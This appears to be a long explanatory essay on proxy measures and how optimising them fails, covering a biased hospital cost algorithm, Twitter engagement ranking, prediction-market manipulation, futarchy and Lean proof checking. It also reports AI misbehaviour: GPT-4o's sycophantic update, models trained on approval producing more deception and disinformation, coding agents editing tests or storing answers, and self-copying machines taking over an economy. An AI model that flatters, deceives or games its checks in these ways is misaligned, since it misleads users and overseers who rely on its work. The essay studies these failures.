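This exercise can show which outcomes follow from which assumptions, and that the dangerous equilibrium does not appear at every plausible setting. It does not establish how much AI agents actually divert, because nobody has measured the key parameter, which is how highly an agent values its proxy score compared with profit. The models that supplied the estimates were trained on much of the same text, so agreement among them would be weak evidence, and their estimates were in effect opinions about systems like themselves. Pinter calls the exercise exploratory and says that identifying the true values would require careful statistical work.

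### Machines that copy themselves

Ely and Szentes reach a bleaker conclusion in the model described earlier, where self-copying machines take over the economy and human consumption falls to zero. The conclusions differ mainly because Pinter holds the agents' objective fixed and lets prices change what they do, while Ely and Szentes let natural selection change the mix of machines. Pinter's agents give some weight to profit, so they divert less when useful work becomes scarce and valuable. In Ely and Szentes's economy, machines that make more copies of themselves become more common whatever they value, and a shortage of consumer goods does not slow them down.

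Even a small advantage is enough for faster-copying machines to become the majority. If they start as one machine in a million and their number grows 5% faster than the rest each period, they will make up half of all machines after about 283 periods. For most of that time they would be too rare to affect prices, so anyone watching prices would have little warning.

The takeover depends on buyers being unable to recognise such machines. If inspections removed an extra 5% of the faster kind each period, it would lose its advantage. Today companies decide which AI models to copy, and can test a model before running millions of copies. But they also tend to keep the models that sell, so the result may depend on whether buyers can recognise the faults that matter.

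## Costs, clicks and approval as measures of welfare

Organisations that run AI systems often judge people's welfare by numbers that are easy to collect. Hospitals have used the cost of patients' care to estimate how much help they need. Social media companies have treated clicks as a sign of what people want to see, and AI developers have treated users' approval as a sign that an answer helped. Comparing each proxy with a more direct measure of welfare shows where it went wrong, and sometimes by how much.

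### Medical spending and medical need

Many American health systems offer extra nursing and appointments to patients with complex illnesses. These programmes are expensive, so hospitals use software to find the patients who would benefit most. The hospitals assume that these are the sickest patients, and the software's developers have often assumed that the sickest patients will cost the most.

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) tested this second assumption on a widely used product. Becker's Hospital Review's *Common healthcare algorithm biased, reduces care for black patients*, citing The Wall Street Journal, identifies the seller as Optum, part of UnitedHealth Group. The software used a patient's insurance claims from one year, but not their race, to predict the total cost of their care in the next. The hospital in the study automatically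 put forward patients who scored above the 97th percentile and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

The researchers had records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients. The scores predicted cost about equally well for both groups. Among the 5% of patients with the highest scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 on average and White patients $34,059. But Black patients were in worse health than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic illnesses and White patients had 3.8. Black patients also had worse blood pressure, diabetes, kidney function and anaemia.

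The gap arose because care for Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than care for white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Everyone in the study had insurance, but poorer patients may struggle to reach a clinic or take time off work. Distrust of doctors, and doctors' own prejudices, may also reduce the care that Black patients get. Even an accurate forecast of spending would therefore have underestimated their needs.

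### Changing what the software predicts

To see how much the target mattered, Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models on the same data, changing only what each one predicted. The table describes the patients each model placed in the top 3%. "Avoidable costs" are the costs of emergency visits and hospital stays.

| Target | Black patients in the top 3% | Share of all patients' costs | Share of all active chronic illnesses |
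|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable costs | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic illnesses | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Predicting illness instead of cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients among those flagged for the programme. The patients flagged this way accounted for more of the illness but less of the spending, which would matter to a hospital that runs the programme mainly to save money.

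The study's best-known figure, a rise in the Black share of patients above the cut-off from 17.7% to 46.5%, is larger but comes from a simulation. The researchers replaced healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until patients of both races at the cut-off were equally ill. Real software would probably raise the share less, because the simulation used the illnesses that patients turned out to have, which software would have to predict.

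Doctors corrected little of the error. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were Black. The figure would have been 18.3% if the hospital had picked patients at random from those with similar scores, and 26.9% if it had picked those with the worst predicted health at each score.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and confirmed the result. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic illnesses than White patients with the same scores. The manufacturer and the researchers then tried a target that combined health with cost, and the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

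The number of chronic illnesses is still a proxy. It gives a mild condition the same weight as a severe one, and it doesn't show whether extra nursing would help. A patient with six well-controlled illnesses may gain less from the programme than someone with two untreated ones.

### Spending as a target since 2019

The study is well known, but spending remains a common target. *Advancing health equity in proactive health management*, a 2026 review, reports that researchers still often measure health by spending or by how often people use services, because health itself is hard to measure.

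Developers now have better ways to notice the problem early. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* describes a method that measures how well a model can learn each possible target for each racial group. The method detected the bias in the cost target with only 1,024 patients, 3% of the available data. Among high-risk patients, the racial gap in this measure disappeared when the target was chronic illness.

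Software has become better at predicting costs, which can make the bias worse. Medicare, the public insurance programme for older and disabled Americans, uses predicted costs to decide how much to pay private insurers for each member. *A Machine Learning Model to Improve Risk Adjustment Accuracy in Medicare* compares the existing formula with a new model called Franklin. For Black members, Franklin explained 48% of the variation in costs (on a logarithmic scale), compared with 14% for the existing formula. Franklin also put 15.8% of Black members in the tenth of members with the lowest predicted costs, while the existing formula put 10.1% there. The share of Black members whose actual costs were in the lowest tenth was 16.0%.

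Cost is arguably the right target here, because the payments are meant to cover what insurers spend. But if some members cost little because they can't get care, a model that predicts cost more accurately will lower the payments for them, and insurers will have less reason to seek them out.

More data can have the same effect. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* uses the 2019 case to study how the choice of risk factors affects which patients the software selects. Suppose two patients are equally ill, but one lives far from a clinic and so goes less often. A model given the distance will correctly predict lower spending for that patient and rank them lower. A model without it would predict spending less accurately but might rank the two patients equally, as it should.

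American law may also do less to discourage such software. KFF's *HHS’s Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026) covers a new rule under which the federal health department no longer uses disparate impact to determine discrimination. A practice has a disparate impact if it applies the same rule to everyone but harms one group more than others. Software that ignores race but still underestimates Black patients' needs seems to have such an impact, and it would be hard to show that anyone designed it to discriminate.

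### Engagement and what users say they want

Social media companies rank posts mainly by predicted engagement, such as likes, replies and viewing time. Economists would call engagement a revealed preference, because it shows what people choose. A stated preference is what people say they want. The two can differ if people click on things they would rather not have seen.

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, compared the two on Twitter, now called X. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American users and recorded the first ten tweets Twitter's ranking algorithm chose for each, along with the ten newest tweets from the accounts each person followed. Participants read both sets in random order and answered questions about every tweet, including whether they wanted to see more like it. The newest tweets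 served as a baseline because they depended on whom people followed but not on the ranking.

The study reports differences in standard deviations. By a common convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. The tweets the algorithm chose were angrier than the baseline (0.47), more partisan (0.24) and more hostile to political opponents (0.24). Among political tweets, the difference in anger was 0.75. Readers also felt worse about the other political side after reading the tweets the algorithm chose (0.17).

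Across all subjects, people only slightly preferred the algorithm's tweets to the baseline ones (0.06), and they liked its political tweets less than the baseline ones (0.18). Yet in Twitter's own experiments, people had spent more time on the site with the algorithm than without it. A company that looked only at time spent would have concluded that the ranking was serving its users well.

### The costs of following stated preferences

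Milli and colleagues also ranked the roughly twenty tweets each person had rated by how much that person wanted to see them, and kept the top ten. This selection was happier than the engagement ranking and less angry, partisan and hostile.

But much of the improvement came from removing the other side's views. Compared with the engagement ranking, the new ranking showed fewer tweets from readers' political opponents and less hostility towards readers' own side, but about as much hostility towards the opponents. It did not significantly change how readers felt about either side relative to the engagement ranking. A user may reasonably want to avoid insults, but if nobody sees the other side's arguments, society suffers a harm that individual users' answers don't measure, much like the harm from the factory's smoke.

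A small change to how the ranking broke ties avoided part of this problem. Many tweets had equal scores because people could only answer yes, no or indifferent. When the researchers ranked the less hostile of these tweets first, instead of ordering them at random, hostility fell sharply and readers did not see more tweets from their own side. However, this version no longer relied on users' wishes alone, because someone had to decide that less hostility was better.

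The new ranking also had the advantage of using people's answers about the very tweets it was ranking, while a real platform gets answers about only a few posts and has to predict the rest. But it had just twenty tweets to choose from, and engagement ranking had already selected about half of them. A platform could search far more widely and perhaps find polite posts from the other side that people would welcome.

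It is less clear whether better rankings would change people's attitudes for long. Milli and colleagues asked people about each tweet right after they read it. They cite a 2023 experiment by Guess and colleagues on Facebook and Instagram, which found that the ranking algorithms had no significant effect on users' hostility towards the other side over periods of up to three months. That experiment could not show whether people write angrier posts when a platform rewards them for it.

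Some evidence suggests that platforms could change their rankings without losing users. In an experiment by Piccardi and colleagues on the same site, moving hostile posts further down did not reduce how often people liked and shared posts. At a workshop, specialists from seven platforms agreed that adding survey answers to a ranking can help keep users. Companies that sell advertising may still hesitate if people spend less time on the site.

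### The flattering version of GPT-4o

Chatbot users can rate each answer directly with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. People also approve of flattery, so these ratings are an imperfect proxy for welfare, although they look better than engagement. AI researchers call a model sycophantic if it gives users pleasing answers instead of sound ones.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update that gave users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks more influence over training. OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, which cover qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The April 2025 update to GPT-4o added a signal based on these clicks, along with other changes. The updated model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

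OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. This can easily happen when several signals are added into one score. Suppose an honest answer scores 2.5 points more than a flattering one, and each of three changes adds 1 point to the flattering answer. A developer who tests each change separately will find that the honest answer still scores higher. With all three changes, the flattering answer scores half a point higher.

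OpenAI's usual checks did not stop the release. Standard tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no test for sycophancy in its release process and decided to trust the users. The user trial was a weak safeguard because it measured approval, which the model had just been trained to win.

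OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later. Its account doesn't give a figure for how much more sycophantic the model had become, so this case is harder to measure than the other two. The company promised to test for sycophancy before future releases, and to block a release over bad behaviour even when users in trials liked the model. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. Measuring long-term satisfaction should catch advice that people come to regret, but it may not catch flattery that they never recognise.

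### Training models to win over an audience

OpenAI changed several things at once, so we cannot tell from its experience how much of the problem came from users' approval. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, isolated the effect of approval in an experiment with two small open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen3. The models wrote sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news stories. Another model, GPT-4o mini, played an audience of twenty people with different biographies, who chose one message from each pair. El and Zou then trained the models on the messages that most of the audience preferred. In a second version, the models also learned to predict the audience's comments.

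According to the paper's summary, sales rose by 6.3%, votes by 4.9% and engagement by 7.5%. Deceptive marketing rose by 14.0%, and disinformation rose by 22.3% in the elections and 188.6% on social media. The figures for sales, votes and engagement show how far above 50% the trained model scored when the audience chose between its messages and the original model's. The 6.3% for sales therefore means that the trained model won 56.3% of the time, not that sales grew by 6.3%. For sales and elections, the summary also pairs a gain from one training run with a harm from another. The table keeps each run's results together and shows how often GPT-4o, acting as a judge, found the harm.

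| Harm | Model and what it learned from | Share of choices won | Rate before | Rate after | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive marketing | Llama, choices | 56.3% | 2.28% | 2.41% | +5.7% |
| Deceptive marketing | Llama, choices and comments | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% | +14.0% |
| Election disinformation | Qwen, choices | 52.4% | 5.70% | 6.97% | +22.3% |
| Election disinformation | Llama, choices and comments | 54.9% | 5.08% | 6.41% | +26.2% |
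| Social media disinformation | Qwen, choices and comments | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% | +188.6% |
| Social media disinformation | Llama, choices and comments | 52.4% | 7.78% | 5.53% | −28.9% |

The 14% rise in deceptive marketing, from 2.28% to 2.60%, amounts to about three more deceptive pitches in every thousand. It may not be real, because GPT-4o judged the messages three times and its figure for the original Llama model varied by more than that, from 1.76% to 2.54%. The rise in Qwen's social media disinformation, about 31 more posts in every thousand, is much harder to dismiss. But on the same task, Llama's disinformation fell while its posts became more popular, so winning approval did not always require more falsehood.

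The false claims were often minor. One model wrote that a watch case was made of silicone, which the product description did not mention. Another reported that a bombing had killed 80 people when the news story gave the toll as at least 78. The models made such claims even though they were instructed to be truthful. El and Zou also count populist rhetoric, which rose in every run, as a harm. That classification is more debatable, since populism can be sincere and a candidate may want it.

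### How far simulated audiences can be trusted

El and Zou checked one result with people. Participants compared product descriptions by the trained and original Llama models and preferred the trained model's in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2%, close to the simulated audience's 55.9%. But the participants only read descriptions, while a real customer who received a case made of something else could return it and leave a bad review. El and Zou acknowledge that real users might penalise invented claims.

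The results also depended on how the researchers described the audience. When they replaced the biographies with basic facts such as age, education and income, the trained models won about as often as before, or more. Deceptive marketing rose by an average of 18% and populist rhetoric by 19%, but election disinformation did not change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell by about 6%. The link between approval and deception therefore seems real but uneven, and these experiments are a poor guide to its size in larger models.

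The results also do not show that the messages became worse overall. GPT-4o flagged fewer than 3% of the trained models' sales pitches as deceptive, and some of the rest may have become clearer or more useful. This is reward hacking in the wider sense, because the models gained some approval by making things up. Establishing proxy failure would require measuring whether people made worse decisions after reading the trained models' messages.

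### Errors present from the start and errors caused by pursuit

Medical spending was the wrong measure of patients' health even before anyone tried to optimise it. Sicker patients usually cost more, so spending was correlated with illness. Predicted spending was even useful for choosing patients, since the 3% with the highest predicted costs had 10.5% of all active chronic illnesses. But at any given level of predicted spending, Black patients were sicker than White patients. The same gap already existed in the records the software learned from, so it didn't depend on patients or doctors gaming the system.

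Approval went wrong in a different way: much like the reward models described earlier, it worked tolerably as a local guide but less well under stronger optimisation. OpenAI still considers a thumbs-down a useful sign that something is wrong, and such feedback did visible damage only after it gained more influence over training. In El and Zou's experiment, Qwen's social media posts rarely contained disinformation until the model learned what its audience liked.

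Engagement is harder to classify. Overall, Twitter's engagement-based ranking served users' stated preferences slightly better than showing the newest tweets did, but it did worse for political tweets. Milli and colleagues compared Twitter's full ranking with no ranking, so their results cannot show whether giving engagement less weight would have led to political tweets that people wanted. An experiment that varied this weight could answer the question.

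The distinction affects how the error can be corrected. OpenAI undid most of the damage by returning to a version of the model trained with less weight on approval. Correcting a hospital's choices required software that predicted something other than spending, because admitting more patients to the programme would not have removed the error. In the simulation by Obermeyer and colleagues, removing the bias raised the share of Black patients at every cut-off above the 50th percentile, so a programme open to the top 10% or the top 40% would still have passed over some Black patients for healthier White patients.

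## Market odds, tests and proof checkers as measures of truth

AI systems may also need a measure of truth, for instance when developers reward them for accurate forecasts or working programs. The objective has to use something a computer can read, such as betting odds, test results or the output of a proof checker. This holds even though truth can look easier to measure than welfare, because events eventually settle a bet and a program either does its job or doesn't. Some of these computer-readable measures are much more reliable than others when people or machines push for a particular answer.

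### Reading a price as a probability

People in a prediction market trade contracts that typically pay $1 if a future event happens and nothing if it doesn't. Someone who believes the event has a 70% chance expects to gain 10 cents on every contract bought at 60 cents, so people with this belief keep buying until the price reaches 70 cents or their money runs out. People who think the event is less likely than the price implies sell. The price therefore combines what different traders know, as Hayek argued prices do, and newspapers report a price of 62 cents as a 62% chance.

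If traders disagree, the price is roughly an average of their beliefs, weighted by how much money they have. Suppose a trader with $9,000 puts the chance of an event at 50% and another with $1,000 puts it at 90%. If each maximises the expected logarithm of their wealth, the price settles at 54 cents. Richer people count for more, as they did in the sale of the last dose of medicine, but betting partly corrects this because, over many bets, money moves towards people who forecast well. If the event happens, for example, the poorer trader ends up with about $1,667 and has more influence on the next market.

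For market odds to be a good measure of truth, some traders have to know something about the event. The market also has to be liquid, meaning that people can trade large amounts without moving the price much. And traders should care only about winning the bet. A farmer who buys contracts on a drought as insurance may pay 30 cents for a 20% chance of receiving $1, and a campaign may buy contracts on its own candidate to make the candidate look strong.

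Early studies found prediction markets accurate, but they mostly examined platforms that capped each person's bets at a few thousand dollars. Kalshi, a large American platform, announced in 2024 that it could take single trades of up to $100 million. In *Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, Smart, Mark and colleagues (2026) simulated an election market with one very rich trader whose valuation was wrong. The trader shifted the price by roughly their share of the market's money multiplied by the size of their error. For example, a trader with a quarter of the money and an error of 20 points would shift the price by about 5 points.

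In the simulation, the shift faded as other traders bet against it, but it faded more slowly when they copied the market price or kept much of their old beliefs. If a trader gives the old belief 30% of the weight in each round, an error of 10 points shrinks to less than 1 point in two rounds, on average. With 90% of the weight on the old belief, this takes about 22 rounds. Some correction was almost inevitable because the other traders received noisy but unbiased information about public opinion. Real traders may not have such information.

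### Changing the outcome of a bet

A trader can also win a bet by changing the fact that settles it. Dai, Jia and Yu (2026), in *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, studied a contract on Polymarket, another large platform, that pays $1 if Bitcoin costs more at the end of a five-minute window than at the start. At first, a single price reading at the close settled the bet, so someone who held the contract could buy Bitcoin on an ordinary exchange in the last few seconds and push the price just above where it started.

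After the contract launched in February 2026, net order flow (the gap between buying and selling) on Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange, jumped by about 50% in the final ten seconds of each window. The jump was about 3.9 times as large when the odds were nearly even just before the close, when pushing the price is most likely to decide the bet. In those windows, about a quarter of the price change disappeared within ten seconds, whereas news about Bitcoin would have had a lasting effect.

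Dai and colleagues then picked out the tenth of windows with the largest late bursts of trading. Normally, a side with odds of at least 90% just before the close lost 1% of the time. Such a side lost 34% of the time when a late burst went against it. The researchers identified 821 accounts as manipulators because these accounts made $8.2 million in the suspicious windows over two months and broke even in the rest. Ordinary traders lost $7.6 million in the suspicious windows.

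Some of the 821 may have been lucky, since lucky traders would also break even elsewhere. A rule change provides better evidence. From 14 August, Polymarket settled the bet on the average price over the last 60 seconds, so a ten-second push moved the settlement price by only a sixth as much. The late surge on Binance then largely disappeared, although news about Bitcoin presumably kept arriving as before. The surge was also smaller, only about 7%, for a fifteen-minute contract that settled on a single reading, probably because ordinary trading has more time to move the price out of a manipulator's reach.

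These traders could make the event happen, so they did not need to distort the odds. An AI agent rewarded for winning bets could also cause the events it bets on, which would make it look like an excellent forecaster.

### Odds quoted as news

Other people may want to move the odds themselves, because readers believe the odds. Polymarket has an agreement with the publisher of *The Wall Street Journal*, and rival platforms supply data to CNN, CNBC and Fox. *Price Dislocations, News Citations, and Epistemic Leverage on Polymarket* (Ibrahim and Zaki, 2026) matched 173.7 million trades from 2024 and 2025 with news articles. In the days after a price move of at least five percentage points with heavy one-sided trading, journalists cited that market's odds about 33% more often than usual.

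A news event could have caused both the trading and the articles, so the result does not show that anyone tried to plant a number in the press. The size of the move also mattered much less than how prominent the market already was.

Ibrahim and Zaki also estimate the dollar flow per quoted move, dividing the flow that accompanies a five-point move by the chance that journalists cite the market within a week. If a move took $20,000 and journalists cited 2% of such markets, the figure would be $1 million. The actual figure was between $0.7 million and $1.0 million for both obscure and prominent markets, because journalists rarely cite the markets that are cheap to move. This suggests that a company or a campaign with a large stake in the odds could afford to influence them, although the figure is not the price of an article.

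The economist Robin Hanson has long argued that markets can cope with manipulators. In *Response to Suri Re Futarchy*, he writes that prices become more accurate when traders expect more manipulation. Manipulators are in effect offering money to anyone who knows better, so informed people have more reason to trade. This works only if informed traders have enough money and nobody can force the bet's outcome the way the Bitcoin traders did. The correction may also come too late for readers who have already seen the distorted price. Ibrahim and Zaki cite an experiment in which the effects of deliberate trades did not quickly fade.

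Suspicion of manipulation can lead to worse decisions even when nobody is manipulating the price. In an experiment by Choo, Kaplan and Zultan (2021), managers who merely suspected manipulation underused the information in prices and chose worse policies.

### Voting on values and betting on policies

Hanson would give market prices much more power. Under futarchy, the form of government he proposes, citizens vote on what they want, and betting markets are used to choose the policies most likely to achieve it.

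Hanson argues in *Futarchy* that many countries are poor because they adopted policies that informed people already knew to be harmful. Putting those people in charge might not help, since they could serve themselves and would soon stop being the relevant experts. A betting market doesn't have to identify experts in advance, because it pays anyone who corrects a mistaken price, while people who overestimate their knowledge lose money until they stop. Hanson's examples of markets that have beaten official forecasts include orange juice futures, which improved on the government's weather forecasts, and an internal market at Hewlett Packard, which predicted printer sales better than the company's own forecasts did.

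Elected representatives would define a measure of national welfare. They could start from gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything the economy produces, and add health, leisure, inequality or the state of the environment. Traders would then bet on this measure in two markets for each proposed policy. One market would refund all bets if the government rejects the policy, and the other would refund them if the government adopts it. The policy would become law if the price is clearly higher in the first market than in the second.

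The measure only has to distinguish good results from bad ones after the fact, which is much easier than predicting them. Hanson (2013) adds in *Shall we vote on values, but bet on beliefs?* that anyone who recommends policies because statistics suggest they will raise GDP should be willing to accept similar advice from a market.

Futarchy would optimise strongly for the welfare measure, so anything representatives left out of it would be at risk, though they could revise the measure.

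### Success given a decision and success because of it

Suppose that times are good or bad with equal chance, and that a national project succeeds 80% of the time in good times and 20% in bad ones. A proposed policy has no effect on the project, but the government adopts it in 90% of good times and 10% of bad times, perhaps because it is expensive. Since good and bad times are equally likely, 90% of adoptions happen in good times. The prices of a contract on the project's success are therefore:

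- if the government adopts the policy: 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 20% = 74%
- if the government rejects it: 0.1 × 80% + 0.9 × 20% = 26%

Both prices are correct forecasts. A trader who offered contracts at 50%, the chance of success with or without the policy, would lose money. But a government that mistook the 48-point gap for the policy's effect would adopt a useless policy. It could also adopt a harmful one, because if the policy reduced the chance of success by 10 points in both good and bad times, the prices would be 64% with adoption and 26% without it.

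The blogger Dynomight devised a case with two coins to show that prices can be unreliable even when the market makes the decision itself, so that no official's private knowledge can influence it. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B always lands the same way, and there is a 59% chance that this is heads. People trade contracts on each coin that pay $1 if it lands heads. A day before trading ends, the organiser reveals which way coin B lands. When trading ends, the organiser flips the coin with the higher price and refunds all bets on the other.

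Before the reveal, someone who buys the contract on coin B can hardly lose. If B always lands heads, the contract's price rises, the organiser flips the coin and the contract pays $1. If B always lands tails, the price falls and the buyer gets a refund. The contract is therefore worth almost $1, although coin A is more likely to land heads.

The trader Bolton Bailey set up this market on the website Manifold. According to *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate*, B's price rose to 90%, and a user created more markets that failed to close the gap. That price makes sense if traders saw about a 14% chance that the organiser would flip the wrong coin.

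In this case the prices were right by the end of trading, but Dynomight's next version doesn't guarantee that. Each day the organiser draws a number from 1 to 30, ending trading on a 1 and revealing coin B's nature on a 2. Until B's nature is revealed, a fair price for it is about 74 cents, so if trading ends before the reveal, the organiser flips B. This does little harm when the coins' chances of landing heads are 59% and 60%. But by the same calculation, B would have the higher price whenever its chance of landing heads was above about 43%.

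### Timing and insiders

In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson accepts that prices in both coin markets are badly biased. He argues that the bias arises when new information comes out after traders set the price and then influences the decision. Governments can avoid this by letting people with inside information trade and by announcing the time of a decision just before making it. If nobody knows in advance when to decide, each day's market can offer three options: coin A, coin B or waiting.

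These remedies work in the earlier example. If insiders' trades revealed whether times were good, both prices would be 80% in good times and 20% in bad times, and the useless policy would show no benefit.

Another critic, Rasmont, argues that a market can create the bias by itself. For example, a market might approve spending half a billion dollars on a giant bronze bull in Times Square as a monument to prosperity. If traders believe that a market approves such extravagance only when the economy is strong, they will take approval as a sign of strength and pay more for contracts that depend on it. Those higher prices lead the market to approve the bull. Traders who know that the statue is a waste cannot profit from knowing it, because their bets pay out based on how the economy does, not on what the statue contributed. A market could also reject a useful stimulus package because traders take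 its approval as a sign of recession.

Rasmont's argument requires traders to have information about the economy that prices do not yet reflect when the decision is made. If prices already reflected all of it, nobody would learn anything new from approval. Hanson's remedies therefore address the right problem, but they may be hardest to apply when knowledge is widely scattered. Markets are most useful then, but prices are also least likely to reflect everything traders know. Nobody has run futarchy on a large scale, so the size of the bias in practice is unknown.

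People who submit proposals could also exploit it. *Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper* considers organisations that use such markets to decide how to spend their funds. In one example, a proposer asks for $600,000 for an advertising campaign. There is a 20% chance that a major exchange will join in, which would make the campaign worth $1.2 million. Otherwise it is worth $100,000, so on average it loses $280,000. But traders expect the market to approve the proposal mainly if the exchange joins, so the price conditional on approval can be high enough for it to pass. Proposers therefore have a reason to leave important details unsettled until trading has begun.

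The same post describes a failure that accurate prices do not prevent. A supplier asks for $500,000 to renew a contract worth $100,000 and threatens to withdraw its services if the organisation refuses. The market correctly predicts that refusing would be worse than paying, so the organisation pays, and other suppliers learn to make threats.

### Random decisions and honest forecasts

Making decisions at random can break the link between the policy and the times, but randomizing only a few decisions barely changes the prices. If the government made 5% of its decisions in the first example by coin toss and every bet still counted, the prices would move from 74% and 26% to about 73% and 27%. If the market counted only the bets from the coin-toss cases and refunded the rest, both prices would be 50%, as they should be.

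Manipulation is cheap when so few bets count. In Rasmont's example, two firms compete for a government contract. A coin toss decides 1% of cases. In the rest, officials choose the firm with the higher price 80% of the time. If a bad firm keeps its own price artificially high, officials choose it in about 79% of all cases. It pays for its false bets only when it wins the coin toss, which happens in 0.5% of cases, so it could afford to risk about 158 times the value of the contract. Honest traders who bet against it would also collect in only 0.5% of cases.

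The computer scientists Othman and Sandholm proved more generally that, in markets that always choose the option with the best forecast, no payment rule can guarantee that a trader who considers only their immediate payment will do best by being honest.

Suppose current forecasts give option A a 70% chance of success and option B a 20% chance, but an expert knows the true chances are 70% and 60%. If the expert only corrects B to 60%, the decision maker still chooses A, refunds the bets on B and pays the expert nothing. If the expert also lowers A to 59%, the decision maker chooses B. The expert then gets paid for improving B's forecast, and nobody tests the false forecast for A. A later trader could profit by correcting A, so the risk of this manipulation is greatest just before trading closes.

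Chen, Kash and colleagues show that strictly honest forecasts require the decision maker to give every option some chance of being chosen. Larger payments can then offset a low chance. If the decision maker takes option A only 1% of the time, multiplying all payments on A by 100 makes a lie about A as costly, on average, as it would be if A were certain to be chosen. But the decision maker must sometimes take the option that looks worse. A hospital might accept that when choosing between two similar drugs, but a government would hardly accept it when deciding whether to go to war. Chen and colleagues also describe a method that avoids this problem, in which a single expert recommends an action instead of forecasting each action's result.

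### Tests passed and tasks solved

Tests give much faster feedback than bets on distant events. A developer lists some inputs with the correct outputs, and a program passes if it produces those outputs. METR and MIRI reported that some coding agents cheat by editing the tests or storing the answers. But even an agent that never cheats can write wrong programs that pass.

Suppose an agent can solve half of its problems, and its wrong programs have a 10% chance of passing the tests. With one attempt per problem, it passes 55% of the time, and 91% of its passing programs are correct. If it can run the tests itself and make up to 20 attempts at each problem, and its wrong attempts are independent, it will find a passing program for 88% of the problems it cannot solve. Its pass rate rises by 39 points to 94%, but it solves no more problems than before, and only 53% of its passing programs are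 correct.

A second set of equally strict tests that the agent never sees would catch about nine in ten of these wrong programs if its gaps were independent of the first set's. Developers often write both sets with the same cases in mind, so the second set probably catches fewer.

Benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare models, also leave out abilities that are hard to score automatically. For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), the research group Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of its employees. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher, although the two models roughly tie on Epoch's benchmark index. None of the six fully met the standard on any task.

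Epoch also found that in research tasks the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to identify the most important findings. A benchmark question with one correct answer tests little of this, because whoever wrote it has already decided what matters. Epoch's grades are also a proxy, based on one organisation's tasks and standards, and the ranking could differ under others. Hand grading is slow, and developers cannot simply leave it to the models, which in Epoch's study preferred their own output to better human work.

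### What a proof checker establishes

A proof checker can withstand far more optimisation pressure than a test. In Lean, a language for writing mathematics and programs that a computer can check, an author writes a statement and then its proof. A small program called the kernel checks that every step follows by fixed rules from the axioms, definitions and earlier results. A proof about a sorting program covers every possible list, whereas tests might cover a thousand.

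An agent that makes a billion attempts to prove a false statement in Lean will still fail, unless the kernel has a bug or the axioms contradict each other. In the earlier example of a proxy with rare exploits, by contrast, a search through ten thousand options almost always found an exploit. Lean's kernel is small, so people can inspect it closely and write independent checkers to compare with it. An author could also cheat by adding the conclusion as an extra axiom, but Lean can list every axiom that a proof uses.

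In November 2026, proof checking allowed mathematicians to accept a proof of 17 million lines, which would take more than six months to read at one line per second without sleep. Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026) that Levent Alpöge had used Anthropic's AI, Claude, to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof was written in Lean, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the day after its release, following several independent checks (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, November 2026).

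People can accept this result without trusting Claude or following its argument, but someone has to read the formal statement and confirm that it means what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis.

The Riemann hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which equals 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + … when s is greater than 1. Mathematicians extend the function to all other complex numbers except 1. It is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and the hypothesis is that all its other zeros have a real part of 1/2. Mathlib, the main mathematical library for Lean, has a formal version only a few lines long. That version also excludes s = 1, because functions in Lean must have a value everywhere and Mathlib therefore had to assign the zeta function a value at 1.

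A careless statement could make the hypothesis too easy to disprove or to prove. If someone defined the function by the sum alone, an agent could disprove the "hypothesis" in a few lines, because Lean assigns 0 to an infinite sum that does not converge, which would make the function zero at 0.3. If someone limited the statement to numbers where the sum converges, it would be true, because the function has no zeros there, but it would not address the real question. The kernel would accept both proofs, because each is valid for the statement as written.

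This danger is small for the Riemann hypothesis. Mathematicians agreed on its meaning long ago, the formal statement is short, and people have used the library's definition of the zeta function to prove other known facts, which would probably have exposed a mistake in the definition.

New statements about software do not have that history. Suppose a developer rewards an agent for writing a sorting program and proving that its output is always in order. The agent can write a program that always returns an empty list, and the proof will be valid because an empty list is in order. To prevent this, the developer also has to require the output to contain exactly the same items as the input. Nobody knows how to write the corresponding requirements for a program that decides which patients should get extra nursing.

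## When a price or score changes what people value

Pricing or scoring something people care about can change how they care about it, whereas rewarding an agent for proving a theorem doesn't change whether the theorem is true. In the earlier examples of proxy failure, what people valued stayed the same, so they could in principle look at the result and see that it was worse. If the proxy also changes what people want, they may see nothing wrong with the result.

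### Value capture

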